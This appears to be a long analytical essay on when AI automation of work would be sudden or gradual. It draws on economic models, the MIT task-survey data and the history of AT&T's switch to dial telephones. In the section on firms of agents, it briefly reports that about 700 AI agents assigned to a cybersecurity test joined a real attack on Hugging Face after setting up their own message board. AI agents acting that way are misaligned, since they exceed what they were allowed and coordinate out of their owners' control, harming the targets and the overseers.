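The need to check AI's work also gives a firm a reason to automate neighbouring steps together. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a firm that can have a person do each step by hand or have AI do it and a person review the result. The firm can also have AI do several consecutive steps as a chain, with a person reviewing only the last one. For example, a data scientist might have AI find the data, analyse it and draft a report, and then read only the report.

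If the AI fails anywhere in the chain, the person asks it to start again. The expected time a chain takes is therefore

time to manage one attempt / product of the AI's success rates on all the steps

Adding a step to the chain makes failure more likely but requires no extra checking. A firm may give AI a step that a person would do better, because handing it to a person would break the chain and add a check.

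Take ten steps that each need five minutes by hand, and suppose that managing one attempt by the AI takes a minute, however long the chain. The formula gives these results:

| AI's success rate on each step | Arrangement that takes least time | Worker's minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everything by hand | 50 |
| 40% | AI does each step, with a check after every one | 25 |
| 60% | Five chains of two steps | 14 |
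| 80% | Two chains of five steps | 6.1 |
| 90% | One chain of ten steps | 2.9 |
| 99% | One chain of ten steps | 1.1 |

The arrangement changes abruptly as the AI improves. At a success rate of about 87%, for instance, the firm replaces two chains with one. But the worker's time doesn't jump there, because both arrangements take about four minutes. Demirer and colleagues expect larger effects in the long run, when firms can redraw jobs and hire people with different skills. In one of their examples, a task takes an expert five hours. With AI that succeeds once in eight attempts, it takes eight hours, but somebody with a fifth of the skill can do it at a lower wage, so the cost falls from 25 units to 8.

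The position of the hard steps also matters. Suppose AI always succeeds on five of the ten steps and succeeds a tenth of the time on the others. If easy and hard steps alternate, the job takes 30 minutes, because the worker has to check each easy step separately. If the five easy steps come first, they form a single chain and the job takes 26 minutes. Preparing a lecture is like the grouped case, since research, slides and examples come in one block. Tutoring is more like the alternating case, because a tutor prepares material while responding to a student.

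Demirer and colleagues combined a US database of occupational tasks with ratings of what AI could do and Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. They found that the steps AI carries out tend to be next to each other. AI does fewer of the steps suited to it in occupations where those steps are scattered, and it is more likely to do a given step if it also does the neighbouring ones. These patterns support the idea of chains, but they don't show any firm crossing a threshold. The researchers used a GPT model to put each occupation's steps in order, so the results depend on the model's estimates of how people work.

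The model probably overestimates how well long chains work. It assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success, but in METR's tests, agents tended to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. The model also always includes a person who checks the end of the chain, so it describes very productive assisted work but not the next step, which is the change that premise 2 predicts.

### Weak links in a whole economy

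If one step can limit a firm, a few kinds of work might limit an economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how much. Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, an economy can't grow indefinitely by improving only some of its tasks. They use 0.3 as their main estimate of σ.

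Suppose machines could suddenly do some part of the economy's work in unlimited quantities, and that this work now accounts for a share s of national income. If nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Work that becomes unlimited | Share of income | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
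| All cognitive labour | One third | 19% | 50% | 238% |

For software, the gain is small at any of these values. For cognitive labour it depends heavily on σ, which economists can't measure precisely for technology that doesn't exist yet. The formula also treats displaced workers as idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there, per dollar, as the existing workers and equipment, the gain would rise from 19% to nearly 80%. Many office workers couldn't do that quickly, so the short-run gain may be closer to 19%, with nearly 80% as the ceiling.

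Jones and Tonetti then simulate growth over time. Automation helps people produce ideas, and those ideas lead to more automation, so growth accelerates. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060. Even in this extreme case, income becomes infinite only when machines take over the last weak links.

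As on the refund desk, switching to machines adds nothing by itself. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people. In the main estimate, if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their later growth in total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined).

These estimates rest on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool how many tasks firms automated each year, a step they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers do. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They also describe the numbers as preliminary.

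Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, draws the same general conclusion, that large gains must wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that weak links may make the dangers of AI arrive before the benefits, since one system that is superhuman at software engineering could help somebody attack the financial system. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, also find that the last stage of automation is slow, but for a different reason. Automation in their model depends on accumulating data, and even when it eventually covers every task, the share left to people shrinks as a power of time. If that share fell in proportion to 1/time, going from 10% to 5% would take as long as it took to reach 10%.

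Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation arrives too late in Jones's scenarios. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, while the blogger expects at least 30% because they think machines will take over tasks earlier than Jones allows for. The two also disagree about how far growth will be constrained.

### Work that can stay human without slowing growth

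A task that machines can't do holds back the economy only if growth requires more of that work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Energy production, logistics and scientific research are likely examples. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level without limiting growth. Restrepo's possible examples include hospitality, the arts and customer support, so an economy might grow enormously even if people still handled airline refunds.

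Restrepo assumes that computers will eventually be able to do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing. In that case machines take over all bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages stay above zero because the computing power needed to replace a worker costs money, but they can't exceed that cost. As computing power grows, labour's share of income approaches zero.

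The change can be gradual or sudden, depending on whether computing power or a working algorithm is scarce. If computers can already do a task but computing power is too expensive, firms automate as the price falls, and workers gradually move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful but no algorithm can do the task yet, employment in that task drops as soon as somebody finds one that can. If the workers have no other task left to move to, their wages drop too. The second case resembles the threshold argument, with reliability as the missing part of the algorithm. In practice, firms would still need time to adopt the algorithm, which Restrepo leaves out.

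| Model | What can change suddenly | What changes slowly | Assumption behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gans and Goldfarb | Which tasks a firm automates | The quality of the machines | Task qualities multiply, and workers can move their time between tasks |
| Demirer and colleagues | How a firm divides work into jobs | A worker's time within a fixed job | A person checks only the end of a chain |
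| Jones and Tonetti | Growth, if machines take over every task | Growth for decades before that | Tasks are poor substitutes, and machines take them over in sequence |
| Farboodi and colleagues | Nothing in the long run | The share of tasks left to people | Automation depends on accumulated data |
| Restrepo | Jobs and wages, if algorithms are scarce | Jobs and wages, if computing power is scarce | Computers can eventually do all work |

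These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because jumps can happen within firms while the economy grows slowly. Demirer and colleagues show that if firms use AI differently, their reorganisations can add up to a smooth relationship between labour, capital and total output. For the economy to jump, many of the last weak links would have to be removed at around the same time.

### How large a firm of agents can grow

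All these models focus mainly on an agent's skill at its tasks. *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), adds the ability to work with others. It calls the first skill competence and the second coordination. Competence raises the output of a firm of any size, while coordination determines how large the firm can usefully become.

In their example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

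competence × e^(1.75m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

Here e is 2.718 and c is the workers' average coordination. The middle factor is the benefit of dividing up the work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The last factor is the cost of having to keep track of more colleagues, and it keeps growing as long as c is below 1. Output per worker is therefore highest at a size of

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

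The best firm size is 6 workers when coordination is 0.75, about 57 when it is 0.97, and 174 when it is 0.99. At 1 and above there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Each time the gap between coordination and 1 shrinks tenfold, the best size grows roughly tenfold, much as each extra nine of reliability multiplies the length of task an agent can complete.

In the example, six of fourteen people are good coders who write badly, six are good writers who code badly, and two do both badly but coordinate well. A firm's competence depends mostly on its weaker skill, so a coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8, while an equal mixture of the two has 5. A human team can therefore outperform an AI that is better than the team's average member. The two coordinators would come last in any test of individual skill, but in a firm they earn more than three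 times what they would earn alone, because they make everybody else more productive.

Unlimited copies of an AI then become available at a fixed price. If the AI matches the average person, all fourteen people keep their jobs, but competition cuts the specialists' pay from 4.15 to 2.90 and the coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. The effect on employment after that depends on which ability improves.

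In one simulation, people and AI already work in the same firm, and AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its competence rises from 3. The firm gradually reduces its human specialists from 4.58 to none as competence approaches 3.3. In another, people and AI work in separate firms, and AI's competence stays at 4 while its coordination rises from 0.80. Near 0.85, all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms, and all twelve human specialists lose their jobs at once. This happens well before coordination reaches 1, so it doesn't require AI firms of unlimited size.

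"Gradually" here refers to AI's ability, not to time. In the first simulation, a 10% improvement in competence eliminates all the specialist jobs. If AI improved that much in a year, the specialists would experience the loss as sudden. The collapse in the second simulation is so complete partly because the workers are so alike. In a real industry, human firms with loyal customers or unusually good staff would survive longer than others.

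Imas and colleagues, who say their scenarios aren't forecasts, suggest that poor coordination helps explain why capable AI has changed the economy so little. They cite several measurements of groups of agents. In one set of tests from 2025, systems of several agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, often because the agents lost information when passing on work or failed to verify each other's results. In another, adding agents cut performance by 39% to 70% on tasks where each step of a plan depends on the one before. Adding agents also gave only about half the benefit of letting one agent reason for longer.

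These figures show that agents had real trouble coordinating in 2025, but nobody has converted them into a value of c, so we can't tell whether agents are far below 0.85 or close to it. The tests also predate the models of late 2026, and more recent evidence is ambiguous. Imas and colleagues cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents. They also count the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a failure of coordination, because the agents were supposed to be doing a cybersecurity test. Yet about 700 agents joined the attack after setting up their own message board, which suggests that agents can organise in large numbers, though not yet reliably for their owners' purposes.

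### Cascades between firms

A firm might also automate because other firms have. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a local economy in which each firm chooses whether to use AI to help a full team or to replace part of it. A firm that replaces people pays for AI only when it has customers, while one with a full team has to pay wages even when business is slow. But the full team earns more from each dollar of demand, for example by customising the service.

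Workers spend part of their wages at other local firms. When one firm dismisses staff, its neighbours lose some customers and find it harder to afford their own full teams. This makes automation more attractive relative to keeping the team, even if automation itself becomes no more profitable. Under fairly mild conditions, every firm would earn more if they had all kept their teams.

To put the paper's central example in dollars, suppose a full team costs $100 and the local market is worth $261 to each firm when every firm keeps its full team. Keeping the full team earns a firm an extra 15 cents on each dollar of that market, or $39.15. That is more than the $37.50 in wages the firm would save by automating part of the team, so it keeps everyone. If every other firm automates, workers spend less and the market shrinks to about $238. Keeping the full team then earns an extra $35.70, which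 is less than the $37.50 in savings, so the last firm automates too.

The tipping point in this example comes when 52% of firms still have full teams. A small improvement in AI can move it: if the full team's advantage fell from 15 cents to 14.8 cents per dollar, the tipping point would rise to about 67%. In a town where 60% of firms had kept their teams, firms would then begin to automate one after another, even if AI never improved again. Expectations can have the same effect. A firm that can reorganise only once every few years may dismiss staff now because it expects its neighbours to, and they may be reasoning the same way.

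This gives a firmer basis to the part of Citrini's imagined crisis in which layoffs reduce spending and cause further layoffs, but such a cascade requires special circumstances. With the central figures, it is possible only if AI can replace between 35.9% and 39.2% of the team. Below that range every firm keeps its team, and above it every firm automates regardless of what the others do. The range shrinks to about a third as wide if wages fall moderately as workers lose their jobs, and it also shrinks if dismissed workers quickly find other local jobs. Differences between firms make the tipping point less sharp and may remove it.

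Banerjee and Wang take the size of the market relative to wages from the US economic census and base the effect of wages on local demand on earlier research into how new jobs create others nearby. They chose the 15 cents as an illustration after looking at typical profit margins, and state that the exercise is "not a structural estimate". With their low and high assumptions, the range in which a cascade can happen moves to around 19% or to between 55% and 63%.

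They don't report a cascade in any real town or industry. One way to look for a cascade would be to compare similar firms that use the same AI. If the mechanism is important, firms that sell to local workers should automate soon after their neighbours do, while firms that sell mostly to customers elsewhere should respond much less to their neighbours' automation.

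## Whether many tasks would cross their thresholds at once

A cascade among neighbouring firms could automate many jobs together, but only in special circumstances. Premise 4 relies on the simpler idea that agents become good enough for many trades at about the same time. Each task may have a sharp threshold, as the refund desk does, but the effect on an economy depends on how far apart the thresholds are.

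### How sharp steps add up to a smooth curve

Economists often explain the spread of a technology with a threshold model. Each user adopts the technology once its price falls below a certain level, or its quality rises above a certain level, and these levels differ from user to user. The mechanical reaper, for example, was profitable only on farms with enough grain to cut. Even if each user switches all at once, total adoption can rise smoothly for decades because users switch at different times.

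To apply this to agents, let F(x) be the share of tasks whose reliability threshold is x nines or lower. If agents have r nines of reliability and gain another every τ months, then

share of tasks done unattended = F(r)

share of tasks that switch each month = f(r) / τ

Here f(r) measures how densely the thresholds are packed around r. Automation is sudden if many thresholds lie close together relative to how fast reliability rises. Suppose thresholds are spread evenly between one and five nines, and agents gain a nine every 13 months, as METR's data imply if the failure rate is constant. The last task is then automated 52 months after the first. If all the thresholds lie within half a nine, this takes about seven months.

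| Spread of thresholds | First task to last, at 13 months per nine | First task to last, at 22 months per nine | Tasks that switch after one release worth a third of a nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four nines | 52 months | 88 months | 8% |
| Two nines | 26 months | 44 months | 17% |
| Half a nine | 7 months | 11 months | 67% |

The last column accounts for agents improving in steps, when a developer releases a new model. If thresholds are far apart, each release automates a small share of tasks, so growth in the total still looks smooth.

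Premise 4 is easier to meet than it sounds. If five years counts as sudden for national output, thresholds can be up to 4.6 nines apart at the faster pace, or 2.7 nines apart at 22 months per nine, and still produce a sudden change. These figures assume premise 5, that firms switch as soon as it pays.

Real thresholds are unlikely to be spread evenly. If most lie near a middle value and a few lie far out, the share of unattended work follows an S-shaped curve. If the thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one nine, that share rises from 10% of tasks to 90% in 33 months at the faster pace.

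### What spreads the thresholds out

Under the break-even rule for checking, a task's threshold in nines is the base-10 logarithm of (L − R)/C, where L is the loss from an escaped error, R the cost of redoing the work and C the cost of checking it. The ratio is 98 for the refund desk and 39 for the translated book, so their thresholds are 2.0 and 1.6 nines. If agents were equally reliable at both tasks, these two very different businesses would stop checking only about five months apart at the faster pace.

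Thresholds depend on the logarithm of error costs, so a task whose errors are ten times as costly needs only one more nine of reliability. For thresholds to spread over four nines, the ratio of error costs to checking costs must vary ten-thousandfold. That is possible, since a wrong label in an online shop may cost a few cents and a wrong dose of medicine may kill somebody. But firms tend to check dangerous work more thoroughly, which raises C along with L and brings the thresholds closer together.

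Agents are also more reliable at some tasks than others, so the date a task crosses its threshold depends on how many nines agents still have to gain on it. Suppose thresholds and agents' current reliability each have a standard deviation of one nine across tasks, and the two are unrelated. The gap between them then has a standard deviation of 1.4 nines, and the share of tasks past their thresholds takes 47 months to rise from 10% to 90%, instead of 33. The gaps vary even more if agents are weakest where errors cost the most, and less if developers put the most effort into those tasks.

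Firm size also matters when a firm has to pay for a system before using it. *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (Thompson, 2026) compares a bread factory with a corner bakery, an example from an article Thompson wrote with Damian Saccocio. A camera system that spots spoiled ingredients costs about the same to build for either, so it may be worth building for a factory that makes over 70 million loaves a year but lose money at the bakery. In an earlier study of about 1,000 visual tasks, Thompson's group found that the work worth automating at the costs of the time accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for those tasks.

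Language models lower this barrier, because a firm can rent a general model and pay for what it uses. Thompson and Saccocio still expect AI to become cheaper than a person "task by task and firm by firm", partly because each firm has to work out where it can trust the model and pay people to review the rest. They add that going from usually right to reliably right is often the most expensive step.

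Regulation can stagger the switch to agents or concentrate it. If each profession has its own rules, some tasks will stay with people long after agents pass the break-even point. But if one law has kept agents out of a whole profession, many of its tasks may switch together when the law changes, including some that agents could have done unattended for years.

### What brings them closer together

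Agents in most trades run on a few general models, so they tend to improve together. Firms also share suppliers, and early users can make adoption easier for later ones. Once one airline has a working refund agent, its supplier can sell the same safeguards to other airlines, and an insurer has some claims data with which to set a price. Suppose thresholds start out evenly spread over S nines, and that every threshold falls as more firms adopt, by k nines in total once everyone has. The time from the first switch to the last is then

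(S − k) × τ

If thresholds are spread over four nines and fall by a total of one nine as firms switch, the change takes 39 months instead of 52 at the faster pace. If they fall by as much as their spread, each switch makes the next one worthwhile until every firm has switched, even if agents don't improve any further. A fall of half a nine is enough to cause this chain reaction when thresholds are spread over half a nine, but it has little effect when they are spread over four.

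Weak links can cause many whole jobs to disappear at around the same time, even when the thresholds of individual tasks are widely spread. Suppose each job consists of ten tasks, with thresholds drawn at random from between one and five nines. A job needs a person until agents pass its highest threshold, which is usually near the top of that range. The middle 80% of jobs therefore pass between about 4.2 and 5.0 nines, which takes ten months at the faster pace, compared with 42 months for the middle 80% of tasks. Tasks would be automated steadily for years with few jobs lost entirely, and then most jobs would disappear within a short period.

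The result depends on every job being a random mixture of tasks. If some jobs contain only error-tolerant tasks and others only dangerous ones, the jobs are as spread out as the tasks. The result is also stronger because the range stops at five nines. With the bell-shaped spread, which has no upper limit, the middle four fifths of jobs are spread over 19 months and the middle four fifths of tasks over 33. Even so, premise 3 gives some support to premise 4. The more varied the tasks in each job, the more likely it is that a few demanding ones preserve many different jobs until about the same date.

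### Thousands of tasks, graded by workers

Nobody has measured the thresholds across an economy, but a group at MIT has measured how evenly AI improves across different kinds of work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) contrast two patterns in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from failing to succeeding at a narrow band of tasks, then reaches the next band. In a rising tide, it improves gradually at nearly all tasks together. Tawil cited an early version of the study as evidence of gradual change.

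The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks from a US government database of occupations. GPT-4 selected the tasks where it estimated a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 wrote one or more realistic examples of each task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 generated the answers. Workers with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation then gave 60,845 ratings, without being told that the answers came from AI.

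They rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge it. A score of 1 to 3 means someone would have to redo much or all of the work, and a score of 4 to 6 means the answer is useful after editing. A 7 is just good enough to use as is, an 8 matches an average worker, and a 9 is better than that. Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

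Mertens and colleagues found that AI success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer. When a task took a person ten times as long, the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures) fell by 0.27, which turns a 60% success rate into 53%. When they fitted the same kind of curve to METR's 2025 data, the log-odds fell by 1.08, enough to turn 60% into 34%. They interpret METR's steeper curve as a "crashing wave" and their own as a "rising tide".

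A likely reason for the difference is the type of task. METR used mostly programming and research problems with definite answers, while the MIT tasks were open-ended and came from nearly every kind of occupation. Very short tasks don't explain the difference, because METR's slope was still −0.99 without them. Errors in the estimated task times would flatten the MIT curve, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap.

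### Together, but slowly

The rising tide supports one half of premise 4 and weakens the other. The best models' log-odds of success rose by 0.411 a year, with no clear difference between short and long tasks. At that pace, models reach any given success rate about nine months later on tasks that take people ten times as long, and 2.3 years later on five-day tasks than on six-minute tasks. Five-day tasks are longer than about 99% of those in the survey, and six-minute tasks are shorter than about 99% of them.

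Success rates are similarly close across fields of work. Legal tasks had the lowest rate, at 49.8%, and the written side of installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 69.0%. At the same pace, success rates would take about two years to rise by that much. Individual tasks within a field may differ by much more, but these results give little sign that AI will master one profession while making no progress in another.

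The success rate on a given task climbs slowly, however. On the MIT trend, it takes almost 11 years to go from 10% to 90%. On the METR-style curve whose 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon, it takes two and a half years if horizons double every four months. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* describes a surge as going from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding in just a few years, which fits the METR-style curve.

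Near the top of the scale, each additional nine of reliability requires a gain of 2.3 in log-odds, which would take 5.6 years on the MIT trend. Thresholds spread over four nines would take 22 years to pass, and thresholds spread over half a nine would take almost three. For nearly all tasks to cross their thresholds within five years, those thresholds would have to lie within 0.9 nines of each other. Whether automation would be sudden therefore depends heavily on which measurements describe the last few nines, and neither study has measured them.

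Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 models will succeed on most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time at the minimum standard, 85% to 96% at the standard of an average worker, and 78% to 91% at that of an above-average worker. They expect near-perfect success at the average worker's standard around 2035. They consider these dates early, because they assume progress will continue at its recent pace despite the rising cost of computing power. Even 97% would be too low for the airline to stop checking refunds, and slightly too low for the publisher.

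### What changed after April

The version published in April used about 17,000 ratings of just over 3,000 tasks and gave a slope of −0.31. With more data, the slope is −0.27. Personal care and service looked like an exception in April, with a slope of −0.93 based on only 485 ratings. With 1,770 ratings, its slope is −0.39.

The projection changed less between April and July than readers might expect from its headline. In April, Mertens and colleagues expected success rates of 80% to 95% by 2029. July's fitted equation gives about 85% for five-day tasks and 94% for six-minute tasks at the start of 2029.

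Estimates of task length were far less stable. In the April version, the best models of mid-2024 succeeded half the time on tasks of about three hours, but July's figures imply about 30 hours. The success rate changes so little with task length that a difference of a few percentage points corresponds to a very large difference in length. A time horizon is therefore a poor measure of progress on this kind of work, and Mertens and colleagues prefer to track the success rate.

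### Answers on paper

The survey tested written answers rather than agents. Every example was about 150 words long and contained all the information the model needed, and the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. The models didn't open files, use a company's software or ask a colleague. Errors had little chance to build up from step to step in the way premise 1 describes, which may be one reason long tasks looked almost as easy as short ones.

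The blog post *Rising Tides*, which its author drafted with help from AI, raises the related worry that workers grade long tasks more generously. It questions whether one of the study's examples, a leadership programme, would take a person a week. A worker who sees a plausible 600-word plan may accept it, even though the plan is a small part of the week's work. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should hurt performance on long tasks and so make the curve steeper, but that is true only if workers mark answers down for what they leave out.

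Grading mistakes could also flatten the curve. Suppose raters accept 85% of good answers and 35% of bad ones. The fitted mid-2024 success rates of 67% for six-minute tasks and 44% for five-day tasks would then correspond to true rates of 64% and 18%. The true curve would be more than twice as steep as the fitted one, though still flatter than METR's. The grading errors would also make progress over time look too slow, and a perfect model would never score above 85%. These error rates are invented, but any random misgrading biases the results in the same direction, and it matters most at the high success rates where firms stop checking.

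The standard for success is also low. A firm can't use a legal brief without reading it just because a reviewer would probably find it minimally acceptable. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* mentions that an AI-generated report by the consultancy Deloitte for a Canadian province was full of errors. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warns against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today.

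### A smooth average can hide a jump

Even if success rates rise as smoothly as the survey suggests, unattended use may not. Thompson and Saccocio point out that a success rate of two thirds could mean that AI does two thirds of tasks well every time and the rest badly, or that it succeeds two thirds of the time on every task. The table shows how much work AI could do unattended in each case if every task had a threshold of 99%.

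| Average success rate | Unattended share if AI always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest | Unattended share if AI is equally reliable on every task |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% |
| 97% | 97% | 0% |
| 99% | 99% | 100% |

If failures are confined to certain tasks and firms know which tasks are safe, unattended use rises in step with the average success rate. If failures are spread across every task, people keep checking everything until the average reaches 99%, and then they can stop checking everywhere. On the MIT trend, going from 90% to 99% takes almost six years. The average would rise gradually during that time, and anyone who watched only the average would have little warning of the switch.

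The jump in the last column also requires every task to have the same threshold. If tasks' thresholds are spread evenly between one and five nines, an AI that is equally reliable on all of them can take over none at 90% reliability, a quarter at 99% and half at 99.9%. A smooth rise in success rates therefore produces a jump only if failures are spread across tasks whose thresholds are close together.

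The survey can't show whether failures are scattered across tasks, because each rater saw only one answer from each of five models. METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 suggest that some failures are scattered and others are confined to certain tasks. If office work is similar, the tasks that an agent always gets right could switch early, and those it gets right only sometimes could follow more abruptly. To find out, researchers would have to give the same model the same office tasks many times.

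## How quickly earlier machines replaced labour

Even if many tasks passed their reliability thresholds together, the economy would change slowly if firms took decades to respond. Premise 5 assumes that they won't, but the history of earlier machines seems at first to count heavily against this. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, closed its last hand-operated exchange 89 years after the invention of the automatic one. American farms still kept about three million horses and mules in 1960, more than forty years after the first popular tractor.

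But a machine can work and still be worse or more expensive than what it would replace. Premise 5 concerns only the time between when a machine becomes worth using and when people use it, so a long delay after the invention counts against it only if the machine was worth using for much of that time.

### Minutes in a city, decades in a country

Early telephone operators connected every call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, and later versions let callers dial for themselves. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32% of its telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the company finished converting them in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California.

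The change from manual to dial service took a few minutes at each exchange, but AT&T's local companies spent two to three years preparing for it. They obtained the regulator's approval, installed the equipment, handed out dial telephones and drew up new directories. Workers then cut the wires to the switchboard and connected them to the new equipment.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, dated these cutovers from company records and some 26,000 newspaper pages, and matched them to census data. They focused on 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, most of which switched all at once. After a cutover, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50% to 80% and stayed down. The lost jobs made up nearly 2% of all jobs held by the city's young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T hired almost all its operators.

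The telephone industry's national employment of operators rose at first, from about 140,000 in 1920 to nearly 190,000 in 1930, although AT&T had by then automated almost a third of its telephones. The network was growing fast, and exchanges that were still manual needed more operators as they added subscribers. The national total in the 1920s therefore hid the harm automation did to operators.

The decline appeared in the 1930s and was steep for young women. Among employed white, American-born women aged 16 to 20, the share working as telephone operators fell by two thirds, from 4.0% in 1930 to 1.3% in 1940. Over the same decade, the share of AT&T's telephones that needed an operator for local calls fell by only about two fifths. The Great Depression probably explains some of the difference, because operators who can't find other work seldom quit, which leaves few vacancies. The remaining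 work, such as long-distance calls and emergencies, also went mostly to older and more experienced women. Entry-level jobs can therefore collapse across a country within a decade, even when the technology is only a little over half adopted.

### The operators and the women who came after them

Up to 40% of AT&T's operators left every year. At that rate, if a local company had stopped hiring when it began to prepare an exchange for cutover, 36% of its operators would have remained after two years and 22% after three, so it could have reached the reduction it wanted without dismissing many people. But the companies needed operators to run the switchboard until the night of the cutover, so they hired temporary ones in the months before it. Many permanent operators still lost their jobs.

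Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, even when they married and changed their names, and compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among those who still worked, the typical pay of their occupations had fallen by 5%, while it had risen by 8% for operators in cities that hadn't switched.

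The US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators for a 1933 report. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back at the telephone company and 33 had work in other industries, leaving 27 with neither.

Younger women did much better. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in employment among those who reached working age after a cutover. The share of young working women employed as operators fell by about 1.5 percentage points, but the share in secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurants by 0.8. Local newspapers also carried about 20% more advertisements for typists and waitresses, which suggests that employers wanted more of them. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing towns, where employers mostly hired men, and cutovers did reduce young women's employment in the places the Depression hit hardest.

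This evidence is encouraging for cases where a machine takes over one occupation with plenty of notice, but less so for premise 4. The young women of the 1920s could become typists because nobody was automating typing at the same time. If agents passed their thresholds in customer service, bookkeeping and secretarial work within a few years of each other, the similar jobs that displaced workers might move into would be disappearing too.

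### Why AT&T took so long

For most of its first thirty years, the automatic telephone switch wasn't good enough to replace operators. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service, partly because operators had become fast and accurate. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that the switch needed about another decade of work to match operators on connection times and error rates. In 1917, AT&T advised its local companies to automate large cities, and Norfolk switched over in 1919.

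AT&T's case is the closest parallel in the older history to a reliability threshold. The company waited thirty years after the machine was invented, but only two after it became about as reliable as a person and seemed likely to save money.

The switch also had to fit the rest of the business. Operators timed calls, wrote the tickets used for billing, helped people who didn't know a number and dealt with emergencies. In large cities, customers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but they couldn't enter a name on a dial that had only numbers. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the beginning of the exchange's name. It also had to teach the public to dial, and some customers resented doing the operator's work.

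Feigenbaum and Gross build a model of this problem, in which one central task is part of every other activity in the firm. Automating the central task saves money in each activity, but the firm loses some of the benefit of having all its work designed for the same technology. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten activities depend on connecting calls. A machine that connects them saves $4 in each activity but adds $5 in costs to each, because billing, directories and the rest are designed for a human operator. The firm would lose $10 even if the machine were free. If it also automates the ten activities, it saves $8 in each and has no mismatch. It then gains $80 before paying for eleven investments instead of one.

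A firm in this position goes from no automation to complete automation because partial automation isn't profitable. That supports the idea that a single firm can automate suddenly, but it also explains a long wait beforehand. AT&T's records contain plenty of evidence that its switch was poor and that its business was built around operators, but they don't show how much of the thirty-year delay each problem caused.

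The next sixty years had a simpler cause. Most of the places still to be automated were small. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers can be connected in more than a billion ways. In a town with a tenth as many subscribers, there are only about a hundredth as many. If the machine saves a fixed amount per possible connection, it pays only when

saving per connection × Q²/2 > cost of automating the exchange

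Halving the cost of automation therefore reduces the size of the smallest town worth automating by only 29%. The cost must fall by three quarters before towns half as large are worth automating. The calculation is rough, since a small exchange needs less equipment, but the order in which AT&T automated fits it well. By 1940, 98% of the fifty largest cities in the study had at least one dial exchange. The share was 79% for the next fifty, 31% for those ranked from 101 to 500, and 7% for the rest.

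Small places sometimes automated early. Some independent telephone companies installed Strowger's switches in rural exchanges long before AT&T used them anywhere. Those exchanges had too few calls to pay for an operator through the night, so even a switch that worked no better than an operator was a big improvement on having no night service.

AT&T's status as a regulated monopoly does not readily explain its slowness, because regulators let it charge more when it invested in equipment, which gave it a reason to install machines. State-run telephone services were about as slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991 to make the same change.

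### Reapers and tractors

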